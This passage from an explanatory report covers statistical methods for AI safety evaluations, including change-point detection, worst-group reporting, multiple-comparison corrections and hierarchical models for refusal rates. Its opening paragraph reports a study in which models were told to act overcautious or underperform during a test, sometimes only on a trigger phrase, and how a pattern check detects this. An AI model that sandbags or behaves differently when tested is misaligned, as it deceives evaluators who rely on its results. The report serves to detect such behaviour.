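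The theory can still help evaluators notice an unusual pattern in one model's answers. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones can have an ordinary score and a very improbable set of answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extremely cautious during a test, either on every prompt, only in their weakest harm category, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. A check for improbable patterns flagged 90% of the runs limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger, but only 35% of those with caution on every prompt, because a model that is cautious throughout answers much like an ordinary strict model. The check also flagged 10% of normal models. When the researchers had an earlier estimate of the model's ability, they could detect 84% of the runs with caution on every prompt by comparing that estimate with the one from the test.

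### Looking for clusters and change points

Researchers with many independent results, such as the accuracies of 80 training runs, can look for two clusters without labelling anything. Hartigan's dip test starts from a curve showing what share of the results lies at or below each value. It measures the largest gap between this curve and the closest curve for a distribution with a single peak. If half of the runs score 0% and half score 90%, the dip is 0.25, the maximum. Zhao and colleagues used the test in an experiment with retrained Qwen models, where chance would produce a dip as large as theirs less than once in a thousand times.

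The dip test can easily miss a small cluster. If 5% of runs score 90% and the rest score 0%, the dip is only 0.025. The test also ignores the order of the results, so it can't show when a behaviour changed.

Change-point detection uses the order. A simple version tries every point at which a series could be split in two. For each split, it calculates the average before and after, then adds up the squared distances of the results from those averages. The split with the smallest total is the estimated change point. Here are invented refusal rates for two models at eight checkpoints:

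| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 12% | 10% | 12% | 40% | 42% | 40% | 42% |
| Model B | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |

For model A, a split after checkpoint 4 leaves a total of 8, since every result is one point from its group's average. A split one checkpoint earlier or later leaves about 679. Model B's refusal rate rose steadily, but the method still places a split after checkpoint 4, with a total of 250. Because the method always produces a change point, evaluators should also fit a straight line. For model A, the line leaves a total of about 390, compared with 8 for the split, so a step describes the results better. The line describes model B better, since it leaves a total of zero.

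Kangaslahti and colleagues' formula for the start of a breakthrough would also give checkpoint 4 for model A. But it uses only three measurements at a time, so a single faulty one can make its result wrong. If the 40% at checkpoint 5 were an error and the rate then stayed at 12%, the formula would place the start of a breakthrough at checkpoint 6, although nothing had changed.

Change-point detection needs closely spaced measurements. If evaluators apply it to an average that hides a jump, it will probably miss the jump, so they still have to choose which groups to track.

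### Reporting the worst group

Evaluators can also keep a single headline number but replace the average with the result for the worst group. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) defines worst-group accuracy as the lowest accuracy of any group:

worst-group accuracy = min(r₁, r₂, r₃, …).

This guards against dilution, because a group with 0.1% of the items can determine the result. It works only if evaluators have already identified the groups.

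The lowest of several noisy scores tends to be below that group's true score. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten groups, and each group has 100 items. The standard error in each group is four points, and the lowest of the ten measured accuracies will be about 74% on average. Chance can also largely determine which group scores lowest. In some experiments in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), the group that was most often the worst of four was worst in only 30% to 41% of evaluations, compared with the 25% expected if all four were equally likely to be worst.

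This noise makes changes hard to detect. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) tested whether revised prompts improved language models. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it found 15 significant gains in the results for the whole test but only two in the results for the worst of ten genres.

Evaluators may also disagree about which group is worst when the groups differ in size. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) adds and subtracts 1.64 standard errors to get an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate for each group. An invented example shows how these estimates can point to three different groups:

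| Group | Items | Measured accuracy | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 78% | 75% | 81% |
| B | 40 | 75% | 64% | 86% |
| C | 10 | 80% | 59% | 100% |

Group B has the lowest measured accuracy, group C the lowest pessimistic estimate, and group A the lowest optimistic estimate. Someone who wants to rule out a serious failure should therefore collect more data on C, but the evidence of a weakness is strongest for A.

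### Three methods applied to eight prompts

The choice of method can decide whether evaluators find a shift at all. Suppose they give eight harmless prompts to an old and a new version of a model, many times each, and get these refusal rates:

| Prompt | Topic | Language | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medicine | English | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | Medicine | English | 50% | 50% |
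| 3 | Medicine | French | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | Medicine | French | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | Law | English | 20% | 80% |
| 6 | Law | English | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | Law | French | 80% | 20% |
| 8 | Law | French | 50% | 50% |

An evaluator who groups the prompts by topic finds no change, because the model refuses 50% of the time on both topics before and after the update. Another evaluator reports only the highest refusal rate for any language. This is also unchanged, at 65%, but the language with that rate was French before the update and is English afterwards. A third evaluator clusters the prompts by their refusal rates before and after the update, and finds that the rate rose by 60 percentage points for two prompts, fell by 60 for two and stayed the same for four.

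The clusters reveal the most, but they don't explain the change. Language can't be the whole explanation, since prompts 2 and 6 are in English and their rates stayed the same. If each prompt has only a few answers, clustering by change will also group prompts whose rates changed a lot by chance. The third evaluator would have to guess what prompts 1 and 5 have in common, write new prompts with that property and give them to both versions.

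### Who chooses the groups

Developers know their systems well and can test them before release. Barocas and colleagues note that outsiders can often see only a system's outputs and may have less money for testing, but that people may find their results more credible. Outsiders may also think of groups that developers overlook. The Gender Shades researchers could not use two existing sets of photographs because darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of one and 4.4% of the other. They built their own set from portraits of members of six national parliaments, three in Africa and three in Europe. The companies later took steps to reduce the disparities the study found.

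Broad groups can hide a shift by diluting it, for instance if an evaluator reports ten prompts about self-harm together with 90 other prompts about health. An evaluator can also create an apparent shift by trying many groupings and reporting the one with the largest change. Ordinary error margins don't account for this search, even when nobody intends to mislead. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) says that its margins leave out the uncertainty from choosing the groups. Barocas and colleagues therefore distinguish exploratory evaluations, which can suggest hypotheses, from confirmatory ones, which test hypotheses stated in advance. Correcting for the number of comparisons also helps, if evaluators disclose every grouping they tried.

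Stewart and colleagues found that the number of differences between two companies' models depended heavily on how test items were grouped. They compared OpenAI and Anthropic models that had the same estimated tendency to refuse harmful requests. When they estimated this tendency from all HarmBench items together, the two companies' models differed significantly on 13 items. When they estimated it separately for direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one such item remained. This suggests that most of the differences came from combining different kinds of request, rather than from peculiarities of each company's models. But the separate estimates can also absorb real differences between the companies, so the second result does not prove that their models behave alike.

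Stewart and colleagues could compare these groupings because HELM Safety, the collection of benchmarks they took the data from, publishes every model's score on every item. If a developer publishes only category averages, outsiders can't regroup the items to check whether a different grouping would reveal a shift.

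## The statistical price of looking at many groups

Splitting a test into groups leaves fewer answers in each group, so each group's rate is less certain. It also creates more rates to compare, which makes it more likely that one of them will change a lot by chance. Both problems are large for the refusal benchmark of Xie and colleagues, which has 44 categories of ten prompts each. Suppose the old version of a model gives no unsafe answers in one category and the new version gives eight, while nothing changes in the other 43. The overall unsafe rate rises by 8/440, or 1.8 percentage points.

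### The standard error of a rate

Count an unsafe answer as 1 and a safe one as 0, and let p be the probability that an answer is unsafe. The variance of a single answer, its mean squared distance from p, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent answers add up, so the number of unsafe answers among n has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n gives the rate and divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

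SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If an evaluator splits a test of n items into k equal groups, each group has n/k items. The standard error for a group is then √k times the standard error for the whole test, provided that the group's rate is close to the overall rate. For 44 categories, √k is about 6.6. With an unsafe rate of 10%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points for the whole test and 9.5 for one category.

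The difference between two independently tested versions has a standard error √2 times as large as that of a single score, or 2.0 points for the whole test and 13.4 for a category. The average's 1.8-point rise is less than one standard error, while the category's 80-point rise is about six. Splitting the test by category makes a change confined to one category 44 times as large but the noise only 6.6 times as large. If the change is the same in every category, splitting increases the noise without making the change any larger.

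Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off in *p1* when they compared standing instructions for a small model. The random noise in each average fell in proportion to the total number of answers. But on competition mathematics, averaging over more problems also shrank the real differences between instructions, because instructions that helped with one problem hurt with another. An automatic search for better instructions made no progress when it used all 30 problems, but when it used two well-chosen problems, it found instructions that also helped on other benchmarks.

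### Forty-four chances of a false alarm

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing has really changed. Evaluators often call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. With 44 independent tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, they should expect about two false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 90%. The Bonferroni correction divides this 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/44 = 0.0011, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

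If each version had its own ten prompts, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value for the category with eight unsafe answers. If the versions are equally safe, the eight unsafe answers are equally likely to be any eight of the 20. There are 125,970 ways to choose eight answers from 20, and in 45 of them all eight come from the new version, which gives a probability of 0.00036. Counting the equally extreme result in the other direction doubles this to 0.0007. The rise is significant even after the correction. A rise from 0 to 7 has a p-value of 0.0031, which is not significant after the correction.

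The test can therefore miss very large changes. If the new version's true unsafe rate in the category is 80%, it will give at least eight unsafe answers out of ten only 68% of the time. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ between two models that answer the same questions. In the simplest case, it is

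n = (z₁ + z₂)² · ω² / δ²,

where ω² is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on a question, z₁ depends on the significance limit and z₂ on the power. For a limit of 5% and a power of 80%, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. With a plausible ω² of 1/9, detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions. Detecting it in any one of 44 categories takes more than 44 times as many, because the stricter limit raises z₁ to 3.25. The requirement becomes about 2,070 questions per category, or 91,000 in total. Evaluators who want results for many groups can usually look only for large changes.

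The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni's. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the categories that evaluators flag, instead of the chance of having any. Evaluators sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and compare the i-th one with 0.05 × i/m. They find the last p-value that is within its limit, then flag that category and all those before it. Here is an example in which four of the 44 categories got worse:

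| Rank | Unsafe answers, old to new | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 8 | 0.0007 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 2 | 0 to 7 | 0.0031 | 0.0011 | 0.0023 |
| 3 | 0 to 7 | 0.0031 | 0.0011 | 0.0034 |
| 4 | 0 to 6 | 0.0108 | 0.0011 | 0.0045 |

Bonferroni's correction flags only the first category. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure flags the first three, even though the second category's p-value is above its own limit. But if only one category has changed, its p-value has to meet the same limit of 0.0011 under both methods. The procedure therefore helps mainly when an update affects many categories.

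### The same ten prompts for both versions

Evaluators usually give both versions the same prompts, so the answers are paired. Fisher's test assumes independent samples and doesn't suit paired answers. The standard exact test for them is the sign test, which uses only the prompts where the two answers differ. If the versions are equally safe, each of these prompts is as likely to have changed in one direction as in the other. The probability that eight changed prompts all changed in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.008. Even if all ten prompts go from safe to unsafe, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 0.002, which is above 0.0011, so ten prompts asked once each can't meet Bonferroni's limit under this test. Eleven prompts could, but only if all of them changed in the same direction.

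Matching the prompts weakens the evidence here, even though Miller calls paired comparisons a "free" reduction in noise. If two models tend to get the same questions wrong, comparing their answers question by question cancels out the difficulty of the questions. In one of Miller's examples, where the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third. But if the old version answered all ten prompts safely, its answers don't vary, so they can't correlate with the new version's. The sign test also ignores the prompts that both versions answered safely, while Fisher's test counts them as evidence that unsafe answers are uncommon.

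### Intervals for ten answers

The formula for the standard error becomes unreliable when there are few answers. For a category with no unsafe answers, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true rates to check the usual 95% intervals, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they contained it less often on smaller tests.

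Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates as equally likely. For the category in the example, the three methods give these 95% intervals:

| Unsafe answers | Usual formula | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0.2% to 28% |
| 8 of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% | 48% to 94% |

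The old version's true unsafe rate in this category could therefore be more than 25%, even though it gave no unsafe responses to the ten prompts. Having 440 prompts overall does not narrow the interval for the category, which depends only on those ten. Bowyer and colleagues make the same point about large benchmarks made up of small sub-tasks.

They also note that Fisher's test is overly cautious with small samples. With their Bayesian method, after a rise from 0 to 7, the probability that the new version's unsafe rate is no higher than the old one's is about 0.0005. A rise to seven would then just pass, because the equivalent limit for a change in one direction is half of Bonferroni's, or 0.0006. Evaluators have to choose the test before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick the one that gives the conclusion they want.

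### More answers or more prompts

Evaluators can reduce noise by asking each prompt several times, but only up to a point. Miller splits the variance of a measured rate into two parts. If n prompts each get K answers, it is

(V_between + V_within/K) / n,

where V_between is the variance of the true rates of different prompts and V_within is the average variance among answers to the same prompt. More answers reduce only the second part. If the prompts' unsafe rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, V_between is 1/12 and V_within is 1/6, which gives these standard errors:

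| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 15.8 points |
| 10 | 2 | 12.9 points |
| 10 | 10 | 10.0 points |
| 10 | Unlimited | 9.1 points |
| 30 | 1 | 9.1 points |
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 points |

In this example, an unlimited number of answers to ten prompts is worth no more than one answer to each of 30 prompts.

Whether this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in its report AI 800-3, which it announced in February 2026 in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

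Repeated answers to the same ten prompts about self-harm can prove beyond reasonable doubt that a model has become less safe on those prompts, but new prompts are needed to show that it has become less safe on self-harm in general. Suppose each version answers the ten prompts ten times, and the new version gives 80 unsafe answers while the old version gives none. It would be wrong to treat each version's 100 answers as independent observations of the category, because they come from only ten prompts. For the same reason, repeats don't lower the sign test's minimum p-value of 0.002.

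The relative size of the two parts varies between tests. NIST compared two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on which models averaged about 83%. On questions about tables of penguins, the models were more consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly, but their results varied more from question to question. The reverse was true for questions about logical fallacies, so asking each question repeatedly would reduce the noise more there.

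*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) reports an extreme case on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. On most tasks, a model succeeded in either all of its attempts or none. Further attempts at these tasks add very little information, although they can cost a lot with an advanced model.

Some evaluators try to avoid the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Miller advises against this. At a temperature of zero, a model that was unsafe on a prompt 60% of the time may always be unsafe, and one that was unsafe 40% of the time may never be. If the rates are spread evenly, this triples V_between from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error for ten prompts is then 15.8 points again, and more answers per prompt no longer reduce it. The test would also measure the model's behaviour at a setting its users may not have.

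### Prompts that resemble one another

Adding prompts helps less if they are variations on the same request. Miller found a large effect of this kind in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong, so the answers are not independent. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlations within each passage, was 1.34 points, about three times as large. On a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was almost twice the usual one.

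If every cluster has m prompts and the correlation between answers in the same cluster is ρ, the clustered standard error is about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

times the usual one. With the 20 rewordings of every prompt in Xie and colleagues' benchmark, each category has 210 prompts, but these still express only ten requests. If answers to different wordings of a request have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 11 times as large as for independent prompts, and the 210 prompts are worth about 19 independent ones. The rewordings are therefore a poor substitute for new requests.

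Clustered standard errors don't solve the problem of small samples. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, they also produced intervals that were too narrow when there were few questions. Only a Bayesian model of the clusters was reliable at every sample size tested.

### Hierarchical models

Evaluators can also make results for small groups more stable by using information from the other groups. A hierarchical model assumes that the groups' true rates come from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution and the individual rates together. Each group's estimate then falls between its own result and the overall mean. This pull towards the mean, called shrinkage, is strongest for groups with few items.

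HiBayES, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, fits models of this kind. Luettgau and colleagues designed it for evaluations with several levels, such as domains, subdomains and questions, and say that it works with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. They also say that users don't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because one model estimates all the rates together. This is partly justified, because groups with few prompts often have extreme results by chance, and shrinkage moves those results towards the mean, so they are less likely to be mistaken for discoveries. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning effort helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a method that repeatedly resampled clusters.

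However, a category that has really changed looks the same as one with an extreme result by chance, and the model shrinks both. A simple hierarchical model makes this easy to calculate. If the overall unsafe rate is m and the standard deviation of the categories' true rates is τ, the estimate for a category with x unsafe answers out of n is

(x + mM) / (n + M), with M = m(1 − m)/τ² − 1.

This amounts to adding M imaginary answers with the average unsafe rate to the real ones. With an overall rate of 10%, the estimates for a category with a measured rate of 80% are as follows:

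| Spread of true rates (τ) | Imaginary answers (M) | Estimate from 8 of 10 | Estimate from 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 35 | 26% | 62% |
| 10 points | 8 | 49% | 75% |
| 20 points | 1.25 | 72% | 79% |

If 43 categories are similar and one has changed abruptly, the estimated spread between categories will be small, so the changed category's estimate will be pulled strongly toward the average. An evaluator who looks only at the shrunken estimates might see a rate of 26% and decide that the category is somewhat worse than average.

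Priors, the assumptions made before seeing the data, can make this worse. HiBayES works with log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In two examples, Luettgau and colleagues chose a prior that favours a spread between domains of about 0.1 on this scale. With an average rate of 10%, a spread of exactly 0.1 would mean that nearly all categories have true rates between 8% and 12%, and the estimate for the category with eight unsafe answers out of ten would be only 11%. Enough data can outweigh this prior. In one of the examples, which had thousands of questions, the estimates for coding and reasoning stayed far apart, at 47% and 84%, but ten prompts in one category can't outweigh the prior as easily.

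Bowyer and colleagues avoid such priors because they want the error bars to depend only on the results. Luettgau and colleagues respond to the general worry about priors by stating theirs and recommending that analysts check what their priors imply before the analysis. Someone looking for outliers could simulate a category with a sudden jump and check whether the model's estimate shows the jump. They could also replace the normal distribution of group rates with one that allows for rare extreme values, and report the raw counts next to the shrunken estimates.

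Under one of Luettgau and colleagues' rules, two models perform equally well if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is particularly risky for small groups, because it can lead evaluators to treat a lack of data as evidence that nothing has changed. Suppose the interval for the old version's unsafe rate is 5% to 15%, based on many prompts, and the interval for the new version's is 0% to 28%, based on ten. By this rule the versions are equally safe, although the new version's unsafe rate could be more than twice the old one's.

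### Selected groups and repeated looks

Even when a flagged change is real, its measured size is probably too large. Suppose the true unsafe rate in a category has risen from 0% to 50%, and an evaluator tests ten prompts and counts the change as significant only if at least eight answers are unsafe. Only 5.5% of tests will reach that threshold, and the average measured rate in those tests is 82%. An evaluator who reports only significant changes will therefore usually miss this one, and will overstate it by about 32 points on average when they do report it.

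This can also make a useless repair look effective. If the developer changes something irrelevant and retests the category with new prompts, the measured rate will fall from 82% to 50% on average. The exaggeration is smaller in tests with more power. If the true rate is 80%, the average measured rate in tests that flag the category is 87%.

Testing many checkpoints multiplies the number of comparisons. Comparing 20 checkpoints with the starting model in 44 categories makes 880 comparisons, which lowers Bonferroni's limit to 0.00006. With ten separate prompts for each checkpoint, a rise from 0 to 9 unsafe answers has a p-value of 0.0001 and no longer passes, so only a rise from 0 to 10 does. This correction is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and tend to behave alike. The evaluator could instead treat the first alarm as a hypothesis and test it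 with new prompts on that checkpoint and the next few, where a lasting change will still be present.

Evaluators can also mislead themselves by adding prompts until a difference becomes significant. If they check at five equally spaced points, using a 5% significance threshold each time, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding samples until the uncertainty intervals narrow to a width chosen in advance. This is safer because the decision to stop depends on precision rather than on whether the result is interesting.

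*Don't Pass@k* also advises evaluators to report a difference only if the two intervals don't overlap. For 95% intervals of equal width, that corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006, which is stricter than 5% but not strict enough for 44 categories. In the running example, the Wilson interval for none out of ten unsafe answers ends at 28%, and the interval for seven out of ten starts at 40%. The intervals don't overlap, but the rise still fails Bonferroni's test.

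### Official guidance in 2026

Governments began to publish advice on these matters in 2026. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2, which has a part on analysing and reporting results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators.

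The July guide recommends calculating in advance how many items a test needs, running several trials per item and reporting uncertainty. It calls it good practice to preregister experiments, which means documenting and approving the plans before testing the model. It also advises using worst-case statistics instead of averages where the purpose calls for it, as in risk assessment.

The guide advises evaluators to explore with a few items, adjust their prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final result. In a benchmark with ten prompts per category, this would leave two or three for the final test. With three prompts for each version, Fisher's test can't produce a p-value below 0.1. According to the guide, the absolute number of items usually matters more than the percentages. Evaluators have to write new prompts for small categories.

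The guide mostly covers capability tests. It excludes refusal tests, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. An evaluator who wants to know which of 44 categories became less safe therefore still has to choose a correction for multiple comparisons.

Existing software can do these calculations. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, offers clustered standard errors, paired comparisons and corrections for multiple testing, all of which are decades old, according to its documentation. Another package, evalstats, also accounts for errors made by automated judges. The paper describing it, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), warns against the common practice of applying statistics directly to a judge's raw scores. If a judge wrongly marks the new version's style as unsafe, adding prompts will only make the false result more statistically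 significant.

### A procedure and its cost

Evaluators can limit the price of looking at many groups by using separate prompts to find changes and to confirm them. For a benchmark with 44 categories, they could proceed as follows:

1. Before testing the new version, name three categories in which even a moderate rise would matter, and write enough prompts to have 40 in each. Give them to both versions and use the sign test. Allow a 2.5% chance of a false alarm for the three together, which makes the limit 0.025/3 = 0.0083 for each.
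2. Scan the other 41 categories with the ten existing prompts in each, and flag any category with at least four more unsafe answers than before. This limit is deliberately lenient, so a flag is only a reason to look further.
3. Write 30 new prompts for each flagged category, give them to both versions and use the sign test again. Divide the other 2.5% by the number of flagged categories. With five, the limit is 0.005 for each.

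If the old version never gives unsafe answers, the test detects a rise in a named category when the new version gives at least eight unsafe answers to 40 prompts. It detects a true rise to 25% about 82% of the time. The scan flags a category 83% of the time when its true rate rises from 0% to 50%. If the true rate stays at 20% in all 41 categories, the scan will still flag about one of them by chance. If five categories are flagged and each is retested on 30 new prompts, nine changed answers, all in the same direction, are enough to confirm a rise. The retest confirms a true rise from 0% to 50% in 99% of cases, so the scan and the retest together detect it 82% of the time.

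| Part | Categories | Prompts in each | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named beforehand | 3 | 40 | 120 |
| Scan | 41 | 10 | 410 |
| Confirmation | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| All | | | 680 |

The benchmark already supplies 440 of these prompts, so the evaluators have to write 240. A single test of all 44 categories would need 26 prompts in each to find the same rise with similar power. That is 1,144 prompts, of which the evaluators would have to write 704. Needing fewer items matters most when experts have to write or label them. Bowyer and colleagues cite a benchmark of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label, or almost $4,000 per contract.

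The new prompts should cover the whole category, because prompts that resemble the ones the model failed on would test a narrower group. If the evaluators suspect that the change affects only such a group, they can state that as a separate hypothesis and write prompts for it too. People should also check a sample of the judge's labels for both versions, particularly in the categories the evaluators are about to report.

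The procedure will miss most small changes outside the named categories. The scan flags a true rise from 0% to 20% only 12% of the time, so any category in which a rise of that size would be unacceptable has to be named at the start.
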